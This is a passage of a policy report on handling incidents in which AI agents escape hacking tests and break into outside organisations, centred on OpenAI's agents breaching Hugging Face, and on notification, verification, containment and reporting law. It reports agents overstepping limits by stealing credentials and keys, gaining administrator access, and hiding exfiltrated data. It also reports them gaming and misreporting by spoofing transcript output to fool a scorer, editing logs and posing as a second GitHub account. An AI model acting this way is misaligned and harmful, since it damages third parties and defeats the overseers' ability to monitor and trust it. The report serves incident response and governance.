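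OpenAI's published 30-minute rule applies to alerts from its own monitors. If a lab applied the same rule to every outside call, a prankster or competitor could halt its research by phoning every day. The lab can avoid this by first asking the caller for a trace and searching its index of outside connections. If the search finds nothing, the runs continue. If it finds a possible match, or if the lab has no index and can't search in time, the 30-minute rule applies. A lab with good records can therefore check a nuisance call without stopping its runs.

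OpenAI also plans to settle who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". The duty officer who can pause a run should also be able to make the first call to those parties, without waiting for lawyers or the press office to agree on the wording.

### A first message and how fast to send it

The following proposal is untested. A lab that has found an escape and a company that suspects one would use the same seven fields, so a coordinating centre could compare their messages.

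| Field | From the lab | From the affected organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "An AI agent in our test entered your systems without permission" | "We have an intruder and want to know whether it is your test" |
| Times | First and last known contact, in UTC | First and last known activity, in UTC |
| Traces | Addresses and accounts the agent used | Addresses and accounts seen in the logs |
| Certainty | "Confirmed from our network logs" | "Suspected, because a hostname looks like yours" |
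| Status | Whether the agent is still running | Whether the intruder is still inside |
| Request | "Replace these two credentials and keep your logs" | "Stop the run if it is yours and keep your logs" |
| Contact | A post, a phone number that someone answers at night, and a case number | The same |

Any field except the purpose and the contact may be marked "unknown". The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the cause were already known. A first message avoids that problem by leaving the cause out. The company needs to know immediately which passwords to change, while the lab can explain the agent's behaviour a week later.

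The message should be short plain text. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos found that decoration makes a notice look like phishing, and that some recipients' filters reject attachments and long lists. The lab should never send a whole password or access token by email. It can name the account and give the last four characters, which is enough for the owner to identify the password or token.

Response times are harder to choose, because labs will soon ignore a limit that none of them can meet. The times below use OpenAI's 30 minutes as a starting point and assume the lab has an index to search.

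| Step | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| A person at the lab answers an outsider | 15 minutes by phone, 1 hour by email |
| The lab searches its index, and pauses any run it can't rule out | 30 minutes after that |
| The lab answers "ours" or "unknown" | 2 hours after the first contact |
| Its evaluators search their own logs | 6 hours after the first contact |
| A lab that has found an escape phones the affected organisation | 1 hour after identifying it |
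| A coordinating centre forwards a query | 4 hours after receiving it |
| Whoever sent the first message sends an update | Every 24 hours until both sides agree to stop |

Anthropic would have missed the deadline for phoning an affected organisation, because it didn't send its notices until after the weekend. In the meantime, the companies didn't know they had at least one stolen credential to replace.

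If nobody answers, the lab should try several other channels at the same time. Suppose an email to the security address, a call to the switchboard and a message to the press office each have an even chance of reaching a person that day. If their failures are independent, there is a one in eight chance that all three fail. In practice the risk is higher, because a small firm closed on Sunday will miss all three.

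A lab can try the affected organisation's press office, whose job is to answer strangers. In 2025, Neef and colleagues wrote to the press contacts of 41 German companies about a survey, and 19 replied. Most declined to take part, but a lab would only need the press office to put it in touch with the head of security.

After four hours without a reply, the lab should bring in the national CSIRT and the company that hosts the affected system. After a day, it should courier a letter to the chief executive at the registered office. It should keep the case open until a person confirms that they have understood the message, because an email can be delivered or a letter signed for at reception without anyone changing the passwords.

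## Checking a claim that an attack was a test, and responding to it

When a lab calls an organisation that its agent has broken into, the person who answers has little reason to believe the caller. An intruder could make the same call, and since the summer of 2026 an AI test has been a plausible excuse for a break-in. The organisation needs proof that the caller speaks for the lab (identity) and that the lab's agent caused this particular break-in (involvement).

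### Proving identity and involvement

Identity is usually easier to prove. The organisation can hang up, find the phone number of the lab's security team itself, for instance in the lab's security.txt file, and call back. It shouldn't use a number the caller gave or trust a familiar voice, which software can imitate. If the lab writes instead, it can sign the message with the private key that matches a public key it has already published. The signed text should include the recipient's name and the date, or somebody could reuse an old message to deceive another organisation.

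The organisation should make these checks from a device outside the affected network. When CISA's red team tested a US federal agency in 2023, the agency's staff investigated mostly on a separate network but still discussed the details through accounts on the compromised one. An intruder who could read such discussions could learn which lab an organisation suspected, then call the organisation posing as that lab.

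An outside evaluator is harder to check, because few companies have heard of it and a convincing website costs little. The company can ask a national CSIRT or the lab whose model was involved to vouch for the evaluator.

To prove involvement, the caller has to know something that was never public, and a stolen credential is the best example. If the company still has the credential on file, it can check the caller's copy without either side revealing it. The company sends a new random number, each side hashes it together with the credential, and they compare the results. A hash of the credential alone would be weaker evidence, because the company may have already sent that hash to several labs as a query, and any of them could repeat it.

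Naming credentials that were already public, like the 14 that OpenAI's agents found in a dataset, proves little, because a stranger could name them too. Naming a credential taken from one of Hugging Face's production servers would be much better evidence.

The company also has to avoid giving the answer away. If it asks "did your agent use this account?", a careless or dishonest caller can say yes. It could instead mix three account names from the break-in with nine invented ones and ask which of them the lab recognises. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 220 chance of picking the right three.

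This doesn't work if the company hasn't noticed a break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had nothing to compare with what it told them. The lab then has to give details first, including a time, a machine and an account that the company can look up in its own logs. Until the company has checked the caller and the logs, it shouldn't open a link, install a tool or send any data at the caller's request, because a fraudster would start the same way.

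### Why one proof is not enough

A caller who knows the details of an attack may be the criminal who broke in, or someone who found the stolen material later. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files from an account at another company, where the agents had stored some of their material publicly, so a stranger might have found them too.

A real lab, on the other hand, can be honestly wrong about which incident it caused. OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face accounts in May, in work unrelated to the July attack. Suppose OpenAI had discovered the May misuse first and had called Hugging Face on 14 July to admit it. Hugging Face had just removed an intruder, so both companies could easily have assumed they were discussing the same incident. The July intruder did turn out to be OpenAI's, but if it had been a criminal, Hugging Face might have stopped looking for whoever had its data.

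| Identity | Involvement | Who the caller could be | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Proved | The lab whose agent broke in | Accept the claim, ask for logs and a list of what the agent took, and carry on cleaning up |
| Proved | Not proved | A lab that may be describing a different incident | Keep treating the intruder as a criminal, give the lab traces to search for, and check whether the incident it describes happened too |
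| Not proved | Proved | The intruder, someone who found the stolen data, or a lab employee on a private phone | Tell the caller nothing, keep a record of the call as evidence, and ring the lab on its published number |
| Not proved | Not proved | A prankster, a fraudster, or a lab that has only begun to search | Change nothing, and make one call to the lab |

The most worrying caller knows the details but objects to being called back. An honest employee loses only a few minutes by waiting.

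Even if the company has both proofs, the lab's agent may not have been the only intruder. About two weeks after CISA's testers got into the federal agency, attack code for the flaw they had used became public, and CISA learned that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw, though it doesn't say where. The company should therefore mark which of the traces it found match the lab's logs. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. If a lab's logs had matched 99% of them, somebody would still have needed to check whether the remaining 176 or so were another intruder's work.

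### Contain first and ask at the same time

Checking the claim should not delay the response. In July, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. If Hugging Face had noticed the first command immediately and then waited six hours for a lab and its evaluators to search their logs, it would have given the agents nearly half the time they needed to gain that access.

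The harm also doesn't depend on intent. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it endangers data or systems "without lawful authority", and its definition does not mention motive. On the day OpenAI came forward, according to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive Clement Delangue said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. By then his staff had removed the intruder and cleaned up, which they would have had to do even if they had known the source from the start.

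A sensible order is:

1. The responders isolate the affected machines and block the stolen credentials. They copy logs and memory first if that takes only minutes.
2. Meanwhile, somebody who isn't needed for containment asks the likely labs, or a coordinating centre, whether the intruder is theirs.
3. If a lab says yes, the same person checks identity and involvement.
4. The responders compare the lab's logs with their own and investigate whatever is left over.
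5. The organisation then changes what it tells the police, its customers and the public about the cause.

This order is compatible with NIST's guidance. NIST lists the nature of the attacker as one of several factors in deciding how urgently to respond, so a confirmed test can justify giving some of the later work lower priority. But NIST treats identifying the attacker as part of the analysis and doesn't require it before containment. It also tells organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents and to take those reports seriously. These reports include a lab's call, even before anyone has verified it.

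A lab might ask the company to leave its agent running for a while so that researchers can see what it does. NIST says that organisations sometimes move an attacker into a sandbox to gather evidence, but it warns that delaying containment can be dangerous and advises them to consult their legal department first. An escaped agent is a poor candidate for this because it has already got out of one sandbox.

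A confirmed test sometimes justifies milder containment. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test at a critical infrastructure organisation, where defenders noticed unusual use of a powerful key on a server that managed many others. In a real attack they would have had to shut down the server, and hundreds of systems with it. They avoided this because the control team told them the activity came from the red team. Those testers would have stopped when told to, but nobody can assume that an escaped AI agent would. Before a company leaves such a server running, it should have the lab's confirmation that the runs have ended and see in its own logs that the activity has stopped.

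### Does "it was only a test" help attackers?

Security staff have good reason to dislike being told early in a response that an attack was a test. Defenders may relax, and a real attacker can use the claim as a cover story with just a phone call.

The federal test suggests that the first danger is real. CISA's red team promptly told the agency's control team that it had got in through an unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers. CISA blames bureaucracy and scattered teams for much of what went wrong, so it is unclear how much knowing about the test contributed. OpenAI's responders also relaxed too early about the scanning on 27 June.

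An intruder could phone the company, pretend to be from an AI lab, apologise for the test, and ask it to leave everything untouched while "our engineers" collect the logs. A forged label marking the traffic as a test would make the story more convincing. AISI's agent did something similar when it used a second account to support its own side in an argument on GitHub.

A false claim helps an attacker only if it slows the defenders down. If a company never delays containment because of a claim, a liar gains nothing and risks exposure when the company calls the real lab. The harder problem is that responders who hear the intruder is a test may slow down despite the rule. To prevent this, a company can borrow an idea from the control team and have one person deal with the claim, without telling the responders about it until they have shut the intruder out. If a firm has only one security person,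 that person should contain the intruder before returning the call.

Checking slows recognition. If it had taken two hours in July, Hugging Face would have learned the source after nine days and two hours. Checking can take far less time with a contact the company already trusts, as when NORAD's north-eastern sector answered the same question in seconds in 2001. The objection is therefore a poor reason to avoid asking, though it does justify checking claims properly.

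Labs can help by saying "our agent broke into your systems" rather than "it was only a test". The first wording is more accurate and doesn't give anyone a reason to take the intrusion less seriously.

### What a confirmed test changes

| Task | What changes |
|---|---|
| Stopping the attack | The lab can end the runs |
| Finding out what the intruder took | The lab can hand over its logs and list the stolen data, the credentials and any copies |
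| Warning others | The lab may know of victims that nobody else can see |
| Searching for a culprit | Investigators can stop, unless some traces remain unexplained |
| Replacing credentials | The company still has to do it, with a better list |
| Rebuilding machines | The company still has to do it, though it may be able to avoid the most drastic measures |
| Keeping evidence | Nothing |
| Telling customers | The company can explain the cause, but still has to tell them |

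The company should ask where the copies of its data are, because agents can hide them in odd places. On 12 July an OpenAI agent took a private 16-megabyte archive from Hugging Face, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform. Someone who found the files there might never have guessed what they contained.

A lab's first answers are likely to be incomplete. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had stopped. They later found another version, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Nothing suggests that this version was attacking anyone, but a company should ask the lab to confirm a week later that everything has stopped. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the list of victims also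 grew after the first announcement.

The same goes for the list of stolen data. Anthropic's September assessment of the most serious case it disclosed in July mentions a bulk download of user data that the July account left out. If the affected company had replaced only the credentials on the first list, it might have missed some. An affected organisation should treat a lab's list as a minimum and replace every credential the intruder could have reached.

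NIST's advice on recovery includes restoring systems from clean backups, changing passwords, and checking the backups for signs of the intruder. NIST adds that the organisation may have to replace hardware if a sophisticated attacker's methods remain partly hidden. Complete logs from the lab could spare the organisation that expense, but they don't make it safe to keep a machine that an agent has fully controlled, because the lab may not know everything the agent changed.

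The company should keep its own evidence even if the lab hands over everything, because the company's logs are its only independent check on the lab's account. NIST recommends weighing the possibility of prosecution and the cost of storage when deciding what to retain.

Customers need to know that somebody read their data, whoever it was. The company should check the explanation before publishing it, because it's easy to blame the wrong party. Fortune reports that Hugging Face changed its account on 29 July to clarify that the agents had hacked a Modal customer's program, not Modal itself.

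### Tools and credentials left behind

Ending the runs doesn't remove what the agents have left on other people's machines. At the critical infrastructure organisation, CISA's red team failed to get in by phishing, then found a *web shell*, a small program that lets anyone who knows its address run commands on a server. It was probably left over from the organisation's scheme inviting outsiders to look for flaws, and the defenders didn't know it was there. The red team used it to get in, and about two weeks later controlled one of the servers that manage every Windows account in the organisation. A criminal who found the web shell could have done the same.

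This happened inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when agents reused the signing key that others had stolen six days earlier. The key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging access tokens were all in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The agents didn't need to hide a program on the server, because they could forge a new token at any time.

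Hugging Face had a similar problem. The agents had used stolen credentials to connect the hijacked program at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. Even if OpenAI had stopped every run on 13 July, that connection would have stayed open until somebody at Hugging Face closed it. Anyone else who took over the program, which was open to the public, might also have been able to use the connection.

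The lab should give the organisation a list of everything its agents created, including accounts, tokens, files, scheduled jobs and network connections, and state exactly when the last run ended. A criminal who takes over anything left behind will use the same accounts and tools as the agents did, so a search of the lab's logs may wrongly match the criminal's activity to the test. Any activity after the last run should count as a new attack until the lab can show that one of its own leftover programs caused it.

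### How far to trust the source's logs

A lab has reasons to slant its account of an incident. In July, SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent corroborated it, because a story about a model hacking its way out also advertises the model's abilities. METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour, but they didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims.

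Agents can also tamper with the logs without the lab's knowledge. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to hide evidence of cheating from an automatic scorer that might fail them for it. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. In one trial, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the actual output was "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. The agents also edited some activity logs they could access, although the transcripts didn't come from those logs. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

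Their motive makes little difference to an affected organisation. Suppose a company asks a lab whether its agent deleted a customer table. If the agent disguised the delete command in its transcript, the lab will search the transcript, find nothing and honestly answer no. A lab should also search network records that it keeps on machines no agent can reach. The affected organisation can then compare the results with its own logs. Hugging Face did something similar in the reconstruction that Schneier quotes, when it matched the agents' logs from the hijacked program with records from its own platform.

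The finding that no agent had altered the original transcripts covers only 7 to 13 July. Agents got much further into OpenAI's network on 19 July, when they read credentials for its monitoring sensors, so the records from that day need a separate check. Anthropic reports no attempt by its models to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents. Each of those runs involved a single agent, with no message board where it could learn from other agents how to conceal evidence.

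The affected organisation's records can be wrong too. At the federal agency, CISA's red team had changed the dates on its files, and the analysts who trusted those dates misjudged when the break-in happened. If a lab's times and a company's disagree, the company should check its own against a log stored on another machine before concluding that the lab has the wrong incident.

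## Duties to notify and reasons to stay silent

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI called Hugging Face after finding Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. No rule clearly required it to. The laws on AI incidents require labs to report to a government office, but the schemes for notifying victims are voluntary. A lab whose logs show a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed can therefore usually decide whether to tell the victim.

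### Voluntary schemes

The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to a duty to tell the affected organisation. According to Axios, members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. The agent's motive would make no difference. Under the draft, a belief that the environment was simulated, which was the main excuse in Anthropic's incidents, "does not remove the duty to report it".

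Members would have these deadlines:

| Who hears | Deadline in the SAFE draft |
|---|---|
| Affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Customers whose data may be exposed | 72 hours |
| The exchange, in confidence | 4 business days |
| The public, in a preliminary report | 30 days, when appropriate |
| Follow-up on what the member has fixed | 90 days |

The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also reports that security, legal and investigative constraints can delay the public report.

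The draft's deadline for reporting to the exchange would have changed little in the summer of 2026. OpenAI went public a day after it matched its traces with Hugging Face's. Anthropic published its first three incidents four business days after identifying them, and AISI took five. But the draft sets no specific deadline for notifying the affected organisation, which is the step that matters most for deconfliction. It says only "as soon as possible", which could be read as anything from an hour by a security engineer to two weeks by a lawyer.

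The draft might have helped more in May, when OpenAI's agents misused access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. That was unauthorised access to another company's system, so the draft would have required a member who recognised it to tell Hugging Face. The two security teams might then have had each other's phone numbers before the July break-in.

OpenAI could not have broken SAFE's rules, because the draft did not exist until August and OpenAI does not belong to the alliance behind it. Neither does Anthropic, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, so the alliance lacks the two labs that have disclosed the most incidents. The draft offers no *safe harbour*, a legal protection for those who report. The Linux Foundation opened it for public comment on 4 August, and no adopted version was known by December.

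The agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum already lets labs inform each other, but it leaves out the companies their agents hit. The Forum's May 2026 brief defines incident reporting as a one-way flow from a company to an authority. It mentions affected parties only under incident response, the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum recommends narrow reporting duties and voluntary channels for near misses, because broad duties could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties.

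Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Google and Meta did not sign, although one of Meta's models had broken into a company's systems during a test.

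### Why California's law may not cover the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes them in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

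| Category in SB 53 | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
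| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

In the second category, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few listed ways, which include a model evading its developer's control, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm. OpenAI's agents did evade control, but the break-in, which left Hugging Face with some servers to rebuild, did far less than $1 billion in damage.

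*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, divides the fourth category into three conditions, all of which an incident has to meet.

For the duty to apply, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unclear, because the agents may just have used every available means to solve their task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research have since found faked command outputs, which strengthen the case for deception. But a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the fakes were only trials, and that the agents hoped to fool an automatic scorer, which isn't a monitor.

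The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would attack a real company.

The hardest condition is that the model acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences somewhat more serious, and that this break-in fell far short of mass injury. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a real company is arguably the sort of warning the law should catch. That is a good argument for changing the law, but a court would have to decide whether the present wording already covers such an attack.

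Legislators deliberately narrowed the law. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, criticised the result.

### What a report under SB 53 would have contained

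Even if the law did apply, this section would not have required the developer to tell Hugging Face about the attack. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

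The report needs only four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It needn't contain an address, an account name or the victim's identity. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a company that suspects a lab can't use one to get a copy. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries, but the details will be anonymised and combined.

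The office could still become useful for matching developers' reports with those from affected organisations. Members of the public may report incidents too, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report in July, and the office might then have had reports from both sides. But the law requires the office to review only developers' reports. It may ignore the public's, and it isn't required to compare the two. Adding three fields to the developer's form would help: who was affected, whether the developer has told them, and which traces the agent left.

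SB 53 also leaves out evaluators. It binds companies that train the largest models, while Irregular and AISI test models that others have trained. Irregular had the network records for several labs' incidents, so a company that knew the most about a break-in could have no duty to report it to California.

New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena, so their laws have the same gap. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats incident reporting as one of the main elements of all three laws.

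California may yet introduce a duty to call the affected organisation. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and such a duty would be a small addition to them. Two months later, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's decisions to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

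Arnold and Llerena want a reporting duty to cover any incident that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. They think this wide definition is reasonable as long as each report stays short. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about too many reports is justified for near misses but not for break-ins. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview tried something forbidden in 7.8% of hacking runs. At that rate, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review would have produced about 11,000 reports. The same review found unauthorised access to outside systems in six runs. A duty to report only when an agent gets into a system outside the test would cover the cases that have a victim and give regulators a manageable number of reports.

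### European deadlines and breach-notification law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory has 2 days to send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

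The five-day category includes cyberattacks and doesn't require an injury, so it fits an escaped hacking test much better than SB 53 does. If it applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. It is less certain that it applied, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack and the Act mainly regulates models on the European market. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. As in California, the report goes to an authority.

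The affected organisation usually has stricter duties than the lab. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a company must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. California gives companies 30 days to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information an intruder has taken. Neither deadline depends on the attacker's intent, and personal data is just as exposed if an AI agent took it while looking for test answers.

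These deadlines start only when the company knows about the breach. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so a duty to tell their own customers could hardly have begun before Anthropic contacted them. A lab that stays silent therefore also keeps the victim's customers from learning of the breach, through no fault of the victim.

A call from the lab can also help the victim correct what it tells the authorities. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, health and digital services, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Where applicable, the organisation must say in the warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. If an escaped agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital will naturally report that suspicion, and national authorities may start looking for a criminal. The hospital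 can correct this in its fuller notification, due within 72 hours, if it has heard from the lab by then.

| Rule | Who tells whom | First deadline | Does the rule make the lab tell the affected organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Members tell affected organisations and the exchange | As soon as possible; 4 business days for the exchange | Yes, if anyone adopts it |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member labs tell each other | None | No |
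| Paris Call | Signatories share alerts | None | Nothing specific |
| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| New York's law, from 2027 | Developer tells the state | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory tells the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No |
| GDPR | Affected organisation tells its regulator | 72 hours | No |
| NIS2 | Affected organisation tells a national authority or CSIRT | 24 hours | No |
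| California's breach law | Affected organisation tells residents | 30 days | No |

### What a lab risks by speaking

A lab's lawyers will first ask whether anyone has committed a crime. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Engineers who believed their test was isolated did not intend to access Hugging Face's systems, and an AI agent can't be a defendant. The engineers' legal position gets much worse if they discover the intrusion and let the run continue. The law thus gives a lab a strong reason to stop the agent but a weaker reason to disclose what it did.

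Civil claims are a more likely threat. A victim who lost at least $5,000 in a year can sue under the same act. However, the act bars suits over negligently designed software, and a lab might argue that this covers an escaped agent. The victim could also sue for ordinary negligence, but would have to show that the lab took too little care and caused a loss. The clearest wording for a first notice is "Our agent broke into your systems", but the victim can quote that in court as an admission.

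Staying silent also carries legal risks, which grow over time. A lab that knows which password its agent stole and says nothing will struggle to explain itself if a criminal uses that password a month later. It will look even worse if a former employee reveals that the lab knew.

Fear of publicity is another reason to stay silent. Announcing an incident reveals to competitors that an unreleased model exists and roughly what it can do. It also attracts press coverage, which is worst for the first lab to disclose. OpenAI was the only lab in the story for over a week in July, while Meta's disclosure on 5 August followed others. Each lab may therefore prefer to wait for another to go first. That would help explain why several disclosures arrived within about two weeks, although OpenAI's announcement also prompted the searches that uncovered some of the incidents.

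The Frontier Model Forum warned in May that companies share less if they fear regulators' penalties, competitors or lawsuits, or if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE despite its lack of protection. But the alliance's members mostly expect to learn from other companies' escaped agents, so they have less to fear from the rules than a lab that runs thousands of hacking tests.

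### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The state had announced an investigation in September, and it served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general has separately demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

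California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources.

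The complaint also lists attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the other 50 or more incidents may have had no outside victim, but outsiders can't tell how many organisations were affected and still don't know it. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

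In an allegation particularly relevant to deconfliction, the complaint says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report instead dates the company's own alert to the day before the two companies compared findings. The court may have to establish which account is right, because a lab deserves more credit if it contacts its victim instead of waiting to be contacted.

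In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's reply that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has found. Pusateri also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every user whom OpenAI misled, the penalty could be very large. The order is likely to matter more than the money, because it could force OpenAI to change how it runs and monitors its tests.

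OpenAI described the warning signs of May and June in its August report, and Bonta now cites such signs against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise other labs to publish less. But much of the complaint is about what OpenAI allegedly withheld. A lab that had given the state a full list would still face a claim of carelessness, but it would be much harder to accuse of concealment.

### What aviation's reporting system protects

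SAFE's backers cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. The system grew out of an accident on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA.

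The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over in 1976 as a neutral party with no power to punish them. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspension, though the FAA may still record that the violation happened. This protection does not apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or revealed a lack of competence, or if the FAA has found the pilot in violation within the past five years.

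An AI break-in is a poor fit for NASA's reporting system. It has already harmed someone, so it resembles an accident more than a near miss, and it may involve a crime. The system offers no protection for accidents or crimes. Airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately, and those investigators, not NASA, read the flight recorders. An Nvidia executive explaining SAFE to Axios compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder, but that comparison fits accident investigation rather than NASA's system.

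Anonymity is an even bigger obstacle, because deconfliction depends on knowing whose test it was, and NASA deliberately destroys the link between a report and its author. SAFE would avoid this problem by having the lab tell the affected organisation directly and send a confidential report to the exchange.

NASA's model would work better for events that have no victim yet. If an OpenAI engineer had been able to describe the agents' message board to a neutral office in June, without naming anyone, the engineer might have warned colleagues and other labs.

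The FAA has a separate programme for companies. An airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a civil penalty if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting fix. This is closer to what a lab would need, because the airline identifies itself and has to correct the problem.

### Should a lab that reports be protected?

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that it brings reports sooner. For example, a lab might find a break-in that nobody else has noticed. Admitting it would cost $5 million in claims and lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $50 million. If the lab cares only about money, it will admit the break-in when it thinks the chance of being caught is above 10%. A safe harbour that cuts the cost of admission to $2 million lowers that threshold to 4%, so the lab will admit incidents it would otherwise have hidden.

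Opponents of the safe harbour can get the same result by penalising concealment. If hiding the break-in cost the lab $125 million, the threshold would also be 4%. An honest lab would still pay $5 million for each escape, whereas under the safe harbour it would pay only $2 million and somebody else, perhaps the victim, would bear the rest. The penalty would therefore give the lab more reason to spend money on a better sandbox.

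But punishing concealment also has a drawback, because a lab can avoid the penalty by not looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and published what it found, but a company that feared a large penalty for every old incident might decide not to search. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments: if a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for it, companies have a reason to do it badly or not at all. A penalty for silence therefore works only if labs must also keep logs and search them.

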